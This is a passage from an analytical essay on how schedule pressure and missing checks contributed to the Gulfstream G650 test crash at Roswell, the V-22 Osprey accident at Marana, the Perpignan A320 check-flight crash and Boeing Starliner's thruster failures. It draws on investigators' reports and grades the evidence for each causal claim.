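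Gulfstream had responded far more thoroughly to a stall like this on the Gulfstream IV. *Gulfstream G650 Accident Report* quotes the investigators' interview with Lee Johnson, that program's chief pilot. During a takeoff test, the aircraft stalled a couple of feet up, rolled right and scraped its wingtip on the runway. The team stopped flying for a while, engineers came from the company's base in Savannah, and they lowered the angle at which an automatic system would push the nose down. About a week later Johnson stalled again near the ground, so they spent a month testing changes to the front edge of the wing until they found one that worked. The rolls on flights 88 and 132 left no mark on the aircraft, which may be partly why Gulfstream treated them so lightly.

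### Twelve takeoffs at Roswell

Takeoffs with one engine at idle resumed on 2 April, as part of flight 153. Two pilots and two flight test engineers were aboard, and five colleagues followed the data from a trailer near the runway. At the briefing the day before, the engineer leading the tests had set a target nose-up angle of 9 degrees and added a stop rule. If the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial takeoff, the pilots were to lower it, add power and end the test.

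He did not say when the initial takeoff ended. The limit could not apply to the whole climb, because the pilots would have to go above 11 degrees at some point to hold V2. The test cards did not include the limit. Two of Gulfstream's test pilots later said the nose could go above the 9-degree target whenever V2 required it, even on the ground, but two performance engineers said it could do so only after liftoff. The crew mentioned the 11-degree limit only once, before the first takeoff at about 07:17.

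The captain disliked the abrupt pull and replaced it with what he called a "nice smooth ramp" of 50 to 55 pounds. The nose came up more slowly, which gave the aircraft more time to accelerate, so he compensated by spending less time at 9 degrees before raising the nose further. In three takeoffs with one engine at idle and the flaps at 20 degrees, the normal setting, he reduced the excess speed from 6 knots to 5 and then to 4, and said, "We must be onto something now."

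Next the crew set the flaps to 10 degrees, which pilots use at high or hot airports. Gulfstream's 6,000-foot guarantee did not cover this setting, but the crew tried just as hard to hit the target speeds. With both engines running, the first two takeoffs were 10 and 12 knots too fast. On the third, the captain barely paused at 9 degrees of pitch, and the takeoff was 7 knots too fast.

On that third takeoff the nose had passed 9 degrees while the wheels were still on the runway, and it reached 11 degrees half a second after liftoff. A flight test engineer in the trailer radioed that the speeds were better but "pitch is a little high". She had also questioned the pitch two takeoffs earlier, when it reached 10.5 degrees. The captain explained that they were no longer staying long at 9 because they were trying to capture V2, and the discussion ended there. Nobody mentioned that the aircraft had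 just reached the angle at which they had agreed to stop. The NTSB thinks that only a brief pause between 11 and 11.5 degrees kept the wing from stalling. This was the most dangerous takeoff so far, but the team was discussing speed at 35 feet, and by that measure it was the best one with this flap setting.

The crew then reduced the right engine to idle for the eleventh takeoff of the day. The captain held the nose at 9 degrees until after liftoff, and the aircraft was 9 knots too fast. Albright argues that a miss of this size should have led somebody to question the target. After the accident, Gulfstream's chief flight test engineer said that the aircraft's liftoff only 1 knot below V2 had been a "fairly obvious" sign of the error. But some of that morning's targets had also put liftoff and V2 just 1 knot apart, and nobody had objected. The captain proposed to try again with less of a pause,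 as "almost a continual maneuver", and added, "I don't know how else we're gonna do it."

The crew began the last takeoff at 09:33. The co-pilot pulled the right engine back to idle at 105 knots and, at 127 knots, called for the captain to raise the nose. This time the captain did not pause at 9 degrees. His movements were almost the same as on the takeoff that had been 7 knots too fast, but he slowed the rise of the nose slightly later, and it was about 1 degree higher at liftoff. The right wing stalled at an angle of attack of about 11.2 degrees, 0.2 seconds after the last wheels left the runway.

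The stick shaker started 1.7 seconds after the stall. The captain pushed the control column forward, as he should have, and turned it fully left against the roll. The right wingtip hit the runway less than half a second after the warning began. His push reduced the angle of attack to about 11.5 degrees, which stopped the shaker but was still too high for the wing to recover. Both of his warnings now indicated that he was out of the stall, but he could not level the wings. He called for power and then pulled back, which deepened the stall. The NTSB found his response understandable and thought it very unlikely that any action at that stage could have kept the aircraft from hitting the ground.

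The jet slid about 3,000 feet across the airport and struck a concrete structure, which broke open a fuel tank. The impact was survivable, and three of the four people aboard had left their seats, but the fire spread too quickly for them to get out. All four died of smoke inhalation and burns. Photographs show the first fire engine arriving about four minutes after the crash. Gulfstream had classed the test as high risk but had not told the airport's firefighters about it, though they had offered to stand by if asked. The NTSB recommended that test teams warn airports in advance, but it was not sure a faster response would have saved anyone at Roswell.

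## The G650 certification schedule and the missing checks

Before the crash at Roswell, Gulfstream had months of test data that could have exposed its errors in the G650's takeoff speeds and stall angle. It was trying to certify the aircraft by the end of September 2011, and the NTSB concluded that this goal helped explain why nobody caught the errors. The investigators had letters, e-mails, recorded conversations and interviews with managers, so the evidence of how a deadline affected the work is much better here than for Chernobyl or Toulouse.

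### A five-year window

A company that applies to certify a large jet in the United States has five years to finish. It has to meet the safety rules in force when that window opens, so it can settle on a design without worrying about later rule changes. Gulfstream's window closed on 28 September 2011. Missing that date would not have ended the program, because under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) a company could file a new application or extend the old one. An extension would have moved the window forward, and Gulfstream would have had to meet any rules that took effect between the old starting date and the new one, which for a one-year delay meant about one more year of rule changes.

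Gulfstream had also publicly promised its customers that it would certify the G650 by the third quarter of 2011 and deliver the first production aircraft by the end of the year. These would be "green" aircraft, which fly but have no finished cabin. Customers would get finished ones in the second quarter of 2012. By September 2012 the company had more than 200 orders for the $65 million jet, according to AIN's *Gulfstream G650 Crosses the Certification Finish Line* (2012). At that price, the orders were worth about $13 billion.

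The program was late well before the crash. In October 2010 Gulfstream planned to finish its own takeoff and landing tests in November and the certification tests by February 2011. But the aircraft's systems were taking longer to develop than expected, and the company completed only half of its own tests in November. AIN (2011), an aviation trade publication, reported that Gulfstream had flown 1,500 hours of a 2,200-hour program by the time of the accident. To fly the other 700 hours in the time left, it would have had to fly roughly 30% faster than its average so far. The 2,200-hour estimate also turned out to be far too low. The test aircraft had flown more than 3,889 hours by the time the FAA certified the G650, although some of the extra flying was a result of the accident.

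### The warnings about the schedule

The FAA's Atlanta office oversaw the certification. On 29 July 2010 its manager wrote to the head of the G650 program about the delays and asked Gulfstream to change the schedule so that it could do the remaining work "without compromises to safety or quality". Gulfstream sent a new schedule in January 2011, which the FAA's project manager considered ambitious but not overly aggressive. By March there had been more delays, and the project manager worried that the pace needed to meet the schedule would harm quality and safety.

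On 25 March Gulfstream asked the FAA to approve the stall-speed certification tests in two parts, to get around a delay with the flight control system. The Atlanta office refused on 31 March because it did not want to approve too many workarounds. It wrote that Gulfstream had admitted unofficially that the program was slipping, but that the company's schedule still showed "a pace that has proven to be unrealistic". It advised Gulfstream to be ready to apply for an extension. The next day Gulfstream presented a schedule that had it ready on 23 April to seek approval for the takeoff and landing certification tests. The G650 crashed the following morning.

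People inside the company had doubts too. The program's lead flight test engineer, who did not lead the takeoff tests, had told senior managers that the schedule had no slack. He said they were willing to accept the risk, apparently meaning the risk of finishing late. The head of the flight test engineering group thought the April date was impossible. The head of the airplane performance group said there "just seemed to be pressure to continue tests, to continue flying". But the director of flight test considered the schedule reasonable, and the head of the program called it "aggressive but achievable".

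The director of the flight sciences department expected the schedule to slip, but said managers did not move the date because "people would take it a little bit easier" if they extended it. This is a common way to run a project, and it may have kept people working hard, but people have to plan around an official date even when they don't believe in it. An engineer who wanted two weeks to study an odd result had to ask for them when the official schedule had no time to spare.

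The FAA could do little more than write letters, because it does not count developmental tests as part of certification and largely leaves them to the manufacturer. Many manufacturers also treat their test procedures as trade secrets. For certification flights, the FAA and Gulfstream had agreed in 2008 on a method of assessing risk, and the FAA would not let these flights begin until it accepted every assessment. FAA staff also attended the G650's safety review meetings, but Gulfstream did not need their agreement to run its own tests, and the Atlanta office had no formal authority to slow those tests down.

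### Where the checks were missing

Gulfstream's written method for the G650, dated June 2009, called for engineers to refine the takeoff speeds using tests of the lowest speed at which the aircraft would lift off. Gulfstream flew those tests at Roswell in November 2010. The engineer leading the takeoff tests finished a draft report on them about a week before the crash, and his supervisor had not yet reviewed it. The performance group, which set the target speeds, did not review it until a month after the crash. The group's principal engineer had looked over the draft briefly with the test engineer on 27 March but did not get a copy. He was not concerned that the takeoff tests would go ahead before his group reviewed the report, and he assumed that the test engineer had all the data he needed.

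More than three months passed between the minimum-speed tests and the next round of takeoff tests, so there was time for the analysis. But the analysis depended on one engineer, who led the takeoff tests, wrote the test plan, oversaw the test cards, led the briefings, ran the tests from on board, analysed the data and wrote the reports. In the weeks before the accident he was also trying to develop the new takeoff technique, preparing tests with artificial ice on the wings and serving on a board investigating the yaw damper.

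Gulfstream's flight test manual required different engineers to run the tests and to analyse them. A former director of flight test wrote it in the 1990s, and he divided the work this way partly to keep the Gulfstream V program moving quickly. By 2011 nobody had updated the manual for more than 12 years. Test staff did not know what was in it, and senior managers knew it was out of date but did nothing. If Gulfstream had followed it, a second engineer could have analysed the minimum-speed data while the first prepared the takeoff tests. Haste alone does not explain the missing analysis, because the company had dropped a practice that would have made the program faster and safer.

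On the day of the crash, the lead engineer also monitored the flight control system while running the test, because the second engineer on board was standing in for a colleague and had never worked on these tests. When the lead engineer asked him why he was so quiet, the second engineer answered that he was "just logging and checking". Nobody in the trailer had been told to compare the aircraft's pitch with the agreed limit. The head of the performance group was there but thought the lead engineer was doing it.

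The NTSB found that Gulfstream had no adequate checkpoint between the minimum-speed tests and the takeoff tests. A technical manager would only have had to confirm that the data from the first tests had been analysed before the second began. The investigators also thought that independent experts should have reviewed the target speeds, or that engineers should have checked them in a simulation. The principal engineer said they had not built a program for this because of the "upfront work" involved. Gulfstream did have a ground simulator. The project's test pilot considered it too crude, but the NTSB thought it would probably have been good enough to investigate the problem.

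Gulfstream also had no rule that an anomaly had to stop the tests. The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual tells teams to stop after an unexpected result until they have analysed and explained it, and the Air Force's test center had a similar rule. Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting such events in flight tests either. The director of flight test heard about the second roll only a few days before the crash. The head of the program and the senior vice president responsible for testing never heard about either roll. The vice president who co-chaired the safety review board did not know that engineers had changed the stick shaker's setting and the estimate of the stall angle.

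The safety review board did not meet again after either roll. The lead engineer attributed the second roll, on flight 132, to a sideways slip, while several managers blamed the pilot's handling. Both sides believed they knew the cause, so neither saw a need to investigate. A meeting would at least have shown them that they disagreed.

### The rolls on earlier Gulfstream jets

Gulfstream had handled this kind of event much better before. On the Gulfstream IV, after the stall that scraped a wingtip, engineers worked out that the wing had stalled at an angle 2 degrees lower than normal, and they studied how the airflow separated before changing the wing. During the Gulfstream V program in the 1990s, an aircraft rolled more than 20 degrees to the right just after liftoff and landed hard. Engineers analysed the event in two reports, one using a computer model, and concluded that the main cause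 was a crosswind at very low speed. They may have had no better idea of the cause at first than the G650 team did, but they tested their explanation.

These comparisons are close because both earlier rolls happened during the same kind of minimum-speed test as the G650's first roll. They show that Gulfstream had the skills to investigate such a roll. But the programs differed in several other ways, so the comparisons do not show that the schedule was the reason Gulfstream failed to do so in 2011.

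Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that the FAA's involvement might have made the difference. Both earlier rolls happened on certification flights in which the FAA took part, while the G650 rolled on the company's own flights. This is plausible, because a company can't easily go on without explaining an unexpected roll when the people who have to approve the aircraft saw it happen.

The earlier events were also more severe, since the G650 touched nothing in its two rolls before the crash. Those rolls probably seemed less urgent for that reason, but they were nearly as dangerous. In both, the other pilot prevented something worse by pushing the nose down. On the day of the crash, the wingtip touched the runway at a bank of 13.4 degrees, only about 5 degrees more than in the earlier rolls.

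Gulfstream may also have lost experience. According to AIN, the G650 was its first all-new certification program since the Gulfstream II in 1965, because the company had certified its later large jets as amendments to that approval. It had also cut its flight test department after the Gulfstream IV and again after the Gulfstream V. The former director of flight test said these cuts made it very difficult to keep experienced people. The loss of experience could help explain why the hazard analysis for takeoffs with one engine at idle omitted a stall near the ground and an uncommanded roll, even though both had happened before. It is a weaker explanation for ignoring the rolls once they had occurred, since engineers had more reason to investigate an unfamiliar aircraft.

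The schedule does not clearly set the G650 apart, because the former director said the Gulfstream V program was fast too. The severity of the earlier rolls and the FAA's presence better explain the contrast, but the schedule may still have mattered in combination with them. Gulfstream had little choice but to investigate a wingtip strike or a hard landing in front of the FAA, but it could choose whether to investigate a mild roll on a flight without the FAA, and a late program gave people a reason to accept the quicker explanation.

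### What the NTSB blamed on the schedule

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the wrong takeoff speeds, the team's increasingly aggressive attempts to reach them and the poor investigation of the two rolls. It cited the schedule only as part of a contributing factor, which was that Gulfstream pursued "an aggressive program schedule" without making sure that people had clear roles, that the engineering had enough oversight and that the safety measures worked. In the Board's view, the fast schedule was dangerous because the company lacked the checks to go with it.

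The Board expressed different degrees of confidence about different steps of this argument. It stated as a fact that Gulfstream's focus on the certification date had created pressure, and that the company's processes did not adequately counterbalance it. It was more careful about the consequences, listing errors that "likely resulted, in part, from schedule pressure". The evidence also points to other reasons for each of them:

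| Error the NTSB linked to the schedule | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|
| Starting takeoff tests before analysing the minimum-speed data | One engineer was responsible for both jobs |
| Setting target speeds without proper use of those data | Engineers reused a method from the Gulfstream IV |
| Changing the pilots' technique instead of finding out why the speeds were too high | Gulfstream had guaranteed a 6,000-foot takeoff |
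| Lowering the target pitch without raising the speeds | Two engineers agreed on it informally and overlooked the effect |
| Adding a pitch limit without defining it on the test cards | The lead engineer was overloaded |
| Accepting simple explanations for the two rolls | The rolls were mild, and the predicted stall angle was wrong |

The schedule is most convincing as an explanation for the changes the lead engineer made to the pitch target and limit in the last week. It is least convincing for the takeoff speeds, because the main error came from a method that Gulfstream had carried over from the Gulfstream IV and wrongly assumed would still work. The team also had some time to study the second roll, since 19 days passed before it tried another takeoff with one engine at idle.

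The NTSB thought that schedule pressure not only left people short of time but also made them reluctant to question assumptions or draw attention to odd results that could slow the program. In its submission to the investigation, Gulfstream accepted "full responsibility" for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. Yet it conceded that its "ambitious" schedule may have made staff less willing to "challenge assumptions and highlight anomalous aircraft behavior". This concession is strong evidence because Gulfstream had good reason to play down the role of its schedule.

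The lead engineer was involved in nearly every error in the table, but he died in the crash, so investigators could not ask him whether he had cut anything short to save time. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, had accused Gulfstream of obstruction for failing to secure accident data, losing a hard drive and withholding an internal safety audit. Gulfstream's president had written to her a few days earlier that any failings by employees were inadvertent. The NTSB's final report discusses a summer 2011 outside audit of Gulfstream's flight testing, which also found that the company needed a stronger safety culture.

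The schedule's role at Gulfstream therefore gets the top grade, "found". Public accounts were less careful than the Board's report. The title of the Board's own press release, *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash*, presents a contributing factor as a main cause. Hersman's remark that after two close calls "the program continued full speed ahead" is closer to the evidence, because she described what Gulfstream did without claiming to know why.

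### Reforms and the cost of the delay

Gulfstream suspended takeoff and landing tests until December 2011, though it resumed other test flights in late May. When the takeoff tests started again, it ran two simulations at the test site to compare with the real aircraft. It also added a stop rule, which had been missing after the two rolls. If the aircraft did not behave as predicted and nobody could immediately find and correct the cause, the team would stop testing until it had a satisfactory explanation.

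The company also rewrote its test manual, adding procedures for reporting incidents, and created a post for an aviation safety officer who reports to the president. *Gulfstream's Party Submission on G650 Crash Published* (Thurber, 2012) lists other changes, including more frequent safety reviews and more help for the test team from design engineers. Gulfstream had appointed a chief safety officer in 2000 but abolished the job two years later because, according to a senior vice president, he did not have enough to do. The NTSB was concerned that the lessons of the accident would fade in the same way, so it recommended an independent safety audit before the company's next major certification program.

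This was one of ten recommendations, of which five went to the FAA, three to the Flight Test Safety Committee and two to Gulfstream. The NTSB wanted the FAA and the committee, a group of volunteers, to write guidance for manufacturers, but it did not ask the FAA to take charge of developmental tests. Two years later, the committee's chairman wrote in a letter, *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), that all three recommendations addressed to it were still open. The FAA had declined to co-sign the committee's letter asking manufacturers for their best practices.

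The Flight Test Safety Committee published its operating guidance in February 2017, more than four years after the NTSB had asked for it. Besides gates and clear rules for stopping a test, the guidance recommends that companies hold managers responsible for how much work they give their staff, track overtime and appoint an independent safety officer who can stop testing. These measures directly address the problems at Gulfstream, but manufacturers don't have to adopt them. In a later order on flight-test risk, the FAA told its staff to encourage companies to develop an approved process for managing risk, but it didn't require one either.

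Gulfstream shared what it had learned. The committee made the company's safety audit checklist available to others, and Tom Huff, whom Gulfstream hired as its safety manager in 2012, joined the committee's board. In *Safety Management In A Fly by wire world*, a talk to other flight testers, Huff challenged the excuse that there is no time for safety work. He asked how a company with no time to do a job properly would find the time to do it again or to clean up after a disaster.

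The FAA certified the G650 on 7 September 2012, a little over 11 months after the original window closed. Gulfstream still kept part of its promise to customers. In November 2011 the FAA gave the aircraft a provisional certificate, which allowed Gulfstream to start finishing the cabins, and it delivered 12 green aircraft before the end of the year. Gulfstream (2011) noted that the Gulfstream V and G550 had also received provisional certificates, so its managers already knew of this way to limit the cost of a delay. The first finished aircraft slipped from the second quarter of 2012 to the end of the year.

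Delaying the first deliveries by about six months and meeting some newer rules was expensive but did not ruin the program. Investigating the rolls would have taken much less time, since even the changes to the Gulfstream IV's wing had taken only about a month of testing.

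## Tests deleted, improvised and halted on the V-22, an A320 and Starliner

Gulfstream flew the tests that could have exposed its errors but misread the results. The V-22 Osprey, built for the US Marine Corps, by contrast began realistic trial missions without many of the tests that might have shown how it behaves in a fast descent. In April 2000, one crashed during these trials at Marana, Arizona, killing all 19 Marines aboard.

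### The V-22 tests that nobody flew

The V-22 is a tiltrotor, with a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors point up for takeoff and landing, like a helicopter's, and tilt forward in flight, like an airplane's propellers. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends quickly with little forward speed, it sinks into that air, and some of the air flows up around the blade tips and back in from above, forming a ring. In this condition, called vortex ring state, the rotor loses lift and the aircraft sinks faster. Adding power can strengthen the ring, so pilots usually escape by flying forward into undisturbed air.

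Any helicopter can get into vortex ring state, and a conventional one will probably hit the ground hard but upright. The condition is more dangerous in a V-22 because one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it. The aircraft then rolls sharply towards the side that lost lift, drops its nose and dives. The Pentagon's director of operational testing warned that this roll might be a pilot's first sign of trouble, and that the pilot could trigger it by commanding a roll or turn.

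*Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a review by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office, is the fullest record of the tests the V-22 program left out. Development flights began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule, partly because of aircraft modifications and unplanned maintenance. Managers restructured the program several times to catch up. To get back on budget and schedule, the program cut one group of handling tests, which covered the aircraft's behaviour near vortex ring state among other things, from 103 test conditions to 49. Crews flew only 33 of those. The other 16 were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with the aircraft heavily loaded.

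The program therefore skipped 70 of the 103 conditions. The auditors did not say how many of the 70 involved fast descents, so it is unclear how many vortex-ring tests were missed. But the last 16 were at low speeds and high weights, much like those of a V-22 full of troops coming in to land.

The program also saved time by postponing some tests until after the operational evaluation, the trial missions during which the Marana aircraft crashed. These tests establish which combinations of height and speed pilots must avoid. The program saved more time by requesting 21 waivers for the evaluation, including one because the aircraft was not cleared to fly in icing conditions. In August 2000, Department of Defense auditors identified 22 deficiencies that the program would not correct and test by December, when the Pentagon planned to decide whether to begin full-rate production.

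In a wider study of weapons programs, GAO found that a failed test could make a program look less attractive and expose it to funding cuts. Managers therefore had an incentive to postpone difficult tests even when they had time for them.

The Navy's operational testers came closest to saying that the missing tests would have prevented the crash. They wrote that the pilots' manual did not explain the danger of fast descents well enough because developmental testing had been incomplete, and that the flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. According to the Pentagon's test director, officials knew that vortex ring state was possible when they set the flight limits for the evaluation, but nobody expected the aircraft to enter such an unusual attitude. A pilot who thinks the worst outcome is a hard landing may take a limit on descent rate less seriously than one who knows the aircraft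 can roll over.

But the manual did warn pilots against descending faster than 800 feet a minute at low speed, and investigators attributed the accident to a combination of human factors, including an excessive rate of descent. The Marine Corps later said further testing had confirmed that a V-22 flown within its limits was not susceptible to vortex ring state. If that is right, a full set of tests would probably have left the limit unchanged and only improved pilots' knowledge of it. The operators at Chernobyl had a similar gap in their knowledge of the 15-rod limit.

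The tests might also have missed the problem. Test pilots approach a dangerous condition in small steps and could have stopped before one rotor lost its lift. The Pentagon's test director noted that other military helicopter programs had left this area unexplored and relied on general restrictions, so the V-22 program might have done the same even with more time. The Navy investigators also could not completely rule out disturbed air from another V-22. Crews had made only four development flights in formation, totaling 11.7 hours. In two other incidents during the evaluation, pilots flying in formation reported a roll they had not commanded.

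The schedule's effect on the tests gets the top grade, "found", because the auditors studied the program's documents and interviewed its managers. The schedule's role in the crash itself is "inferred", because it depends on what the missing tests would have revealed and whether the crew would then have flown differently.

### A check flight without its airspace

At Perpignan in southern France, a crew rearranged a set of checks during the flight. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany was preparing to return a leased Airbus A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a check flight first. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French civil aviation accident investigator, the aircraft carried two crew and five passengers. One passenger was an Air New Zealand pilot, who sat in the cockpit to record the results. The others were three of the airline's engineers and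 an official from New Zealand's aviation authority.

Airbus did not publish guidance for airlines on such flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report. Air New Zealand had compiled a list of checks from the manual Airbus uses when it hands over new aircraft. Airbus requires a qualified test pilot and a test engineer on its handover flights. Neither XL pilot had trained for such flights, and the Air New Zealand pilot had never flown one.

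XL had also not arranged suitable airspace. A controller who saw the flight plan called a colleague to ask whether the crew had permission for a "disguised test flight". Controllers had already accommodated a similar flight by an XL Boeing 737 that day, although one of them thought it belonged in airspace reserved for tests. When the A320's co-pilot asked to fly a full circle, the controller refused because the aircraft was among ordinary traffic.

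The refusal was reasonable and the crew did not dispute it, but it covered only the airspace, and they still had a list of checks to complete. They shortened the flight and, in the BEA's words, had to "adapt and improvise". The Chernobyl test also went ahead under different conditions after the grid controller postponed it.

One remaining item was a low-speed check of the A320's protection against stalling. The pilot slows the aircraft, which increases the angle of attack, and waits for the computers to act. They should first stop trimming the nose upwards, then apply full power automatically. If the pilot keeps pulling back, they should hold the wing just below the angle at which it stalls. The crew departed from Airbus's instructions for this check in several ways:

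| Airbus's instructions | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Stay at or above about 10,000 feet | Started at 4,080 feet while descending |
| Review the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight | Did not review them |
| Lose one knot of speed per second | Slowed rapidly from 167 knots |
| Carry a test pilot and a test engineer | Had three airline pilots in the cockpit |

Crews normally flew this check at about 14,000 feet, according to FlightGlobal. Height mattered because the pilot was relying on the system he was testing to keep the aircraft from stalling. Under the Airbus manual, crews should therefore expect that the system may not work and decide beforehand how they will stop. The speed display showed where the protections should start to act. The crew would have had a usable stop rule if they had agreed to break off the check as soon as the aircraft passed one of those speeds without the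 protections responding.

The protections could not work that day. Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft, probably without properly covering the sensors that measure the angle of attack. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze when the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. Two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal angles for cruising, so the computers could not detect that the aircraft was close to a stall as it slowed. They kept trimming the nose upwards until the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, reached its limit.

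The third sensor triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full power and pushed the nose down, but the extra power raised it again, and the stabiliser was still at its nose-up limit. The automatic trim had switched off, and the displays showed a message to trim by hand. Neither pilot did, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning.

Another 6,000 feet or more would have given the crew time to read that message, but it would not have guaranteed a recovery. The BEA found that the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and they might still not have understood it with more height.

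Some evidence suggests the crew were short of time. The XL pilots had started travelling at 05:30, and the flight took off at 15:44, more than two hours late. The lease was about to expire, and the aircraft was due to continue to Frankfurt and then New Zealand. The BEA thought fatigue might have affected the XL pilots, but the Foundation's account includes no finding that the lease date or the late departure made them hurry.

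The captain's words suggest that convenience mattered more. A few minutes before the check, he told the Air New Zealand pilot that they would do it on the way to Frankfurt or leave it out. He changed his mind after the controller cleared the aircraft down to 2,000 feet and it came out of the cloud. They were over the sea, already slowing to land, and the check seemed to require slowing only a little more. Postponing it would have meant asking another controller for permission, or perhaps arranging another flight. The low altitude was the main reason to wait, but nobody discussed the altitude limit.

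The lease date gets the lowest grade, "alleged", because nothing shows that it influenced the captain. He was also running out of time to finish the check before landing, and the effect of this on him can be "inferred" from when he changed his mind. The BEA did establish that the controller's refusal of airspace disrupted the flight, but the refusal did not set a deadline.

### Starliner's unexplained thruster failures

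In 2024, NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule, although it had a history of thruster failures that engineers did not fully understand, and then decided not to bring them home in it. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to build separate capsules for flights to the International Space Station. It wanted one to be available if the other was delayed or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020, but Starliner was years late.

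Starliner steers with small thrusters, many of them in a service module behind the crew's cabin. On the first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the thrusters fire too much, and ten of them failed. In August 2021 Boeing called off the next launch because 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system had stuck shut. It replaced the service module, but when the capsule flew in May 2022, three more thrusters failed.

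NASA's administrator criticised the investigations of these flights in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026). He wrote that investigators often fixed the immediate cause and looked no further, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". Sometimes they got even the immediate cause wrong because they had not followed the data far enough. Gulfstream had stopped short in the same way when it explained the G650's first roll.

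Ground tests before the first flight had also shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, meaning hotter than the conditions in which it had shown that they worked. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes NASA's investigators, who judged that the agency accepted this risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The crewed flight was supposed to be the last step before NASA approved Starliner for regular service, so the uncrewed flights had been its chance to settle such questions without risking anyone.

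Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward to dock, and the crew had less control over where it pointed. According to R&D World, the flight rules called for breaking off the approach after the first two failures. Controllers and the crew instead kept the capsule near the station, recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

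NASA's investigators praised this departure from the rules because they judged that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk. The successful docking may have made the choice look better than it was, but the investigators had a technical argument for it. The team also had to decide while the thrusters were failing, whereas NASA had about two years after the previous flight to decide whether they were fit for a crew.

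### Forty-one months close to a launch

NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the report a year later. The investigators interviewed 66 people about the organisation of the mission. They found that Starliner had been within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight. The program had scheduled more than thirty launch attempts for the crewed flight alone, which Isaacman said had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

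Repeated short delays can put more pressure on a team than one long delay. Engineers can plan a long series of thruster tests if managers postpone a launch by two years, but if the same two years pass in delays of a month or two, the launch always seems too close to start one. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that being constantly close to launch "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative". They also blamed it for fatigue and a loss of trust among the staff.

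The thirty attempts also show that NASA and Boeing were willing to postpone a launch. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off supervision of Boeing, Boeing's poor engineering of the whole system, and a NASA culture that put too much weight on having two successful providers. The schedule was not one of them. Many witnesses believed that managers of NASA's Commercial Crew Program could succeed only if Starliner launched. That belief could push people to accept a risk even without a launch date, although a date would add to the pressure.

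Isaacman had some reason to criticize his predecessors' decisions, and he had flown on Crew Dragon twice. But the investigators' findings do not depend on him, because they completed their report in November 2025, a month before he took office.

### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

NASA had planned for the astronauts to return after 8 to 14 days. A few weeks into the flight, Steve Stich, manager of the Commercial Crew Program, said the plan was still to bring them home on Starliner. Engineers could test the thrusters on the docked capsule, but not under the full conditions of a return, so they ran tests on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico. According to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), the team fired a new thruster more than 1,000 times to imitate the flight to the station, then put it through five simulated returns. The team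 then ran longer and more frequent firings to get closer to the heat of the real flight.

The tests gave engineers a likely explanation, but no assurance that the thrusters would work on the way home. The engineers found that Teflon in a valve had bulged, The Space Review reported that August. NASA's investigators later concluded that this probably restricted the flow of oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, and that some of the oxidiser had also turned to vapour. The root cause was still unknown in 2026.

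Technical teams said they did not have enough time to study the data between meetings about the crew's return. The meetings had no published agenda, and people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided how the crew would come home. Interviewees described yelling, and some thought Boeing and the program's managers were lobbying for Starliner instead of presenting the evidence neutrally.

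Some participants also felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Robert Lund had described the same reversal after the Challenger launch. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, later argued that the agency should have ruled out Starliner for the return until engineers could be sure the failures would not recur, instead of working towards proving that the capsule was safe. He also thought that formally declaring a mishap or a close call after the docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. NASA did not declare either, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, though the costs eventually reached about 100 times the $2 million threshold for its most serious class of mishap.

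Despite this pressure, NASA decided in August to send the capsule home empty. After it landed, Stich said "we didn't have confidence in the certainty of the thruster performance", according to The Space Review. NASA treated this uncertainty as a reason not to put people aboard, even though nobody had shown that the thrusters would fail.

NASA could apply this standard because Wilmore and Williams were safe on the station and could come home another way. Waiting gave engineers time to run the ground tests, and the astronauts had asked for more data and testing. They returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, more than eight months after launch. Having a second type of capsule allowed NASA to stop using Starliner, although its wish to keep two types had also encouraged it to take risks with Starliner.

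Starliner landed safely in September 2024, but a thruster in the crew module failed on the way down. One more failure would have caused a loss of control that killed anyone aboard. The leading theory is that corrosion caused the failure, a different problem from the one that had worried engineers that summer. The safe landing is therefore poor evidence that NASA was too cautious. The thruster failure does not prove that NASA's earlier reasoning was right, but it shows that Starliner had faults nobody had found.

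At the February 2026 press conference, Isaacman said that NASA would not put another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the causes of the failures. He also wanted to avoid "establishing endless target launch dates that we were unable to meet". By June the next flight, which will be uncrewed, still had no firm date and could be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*.

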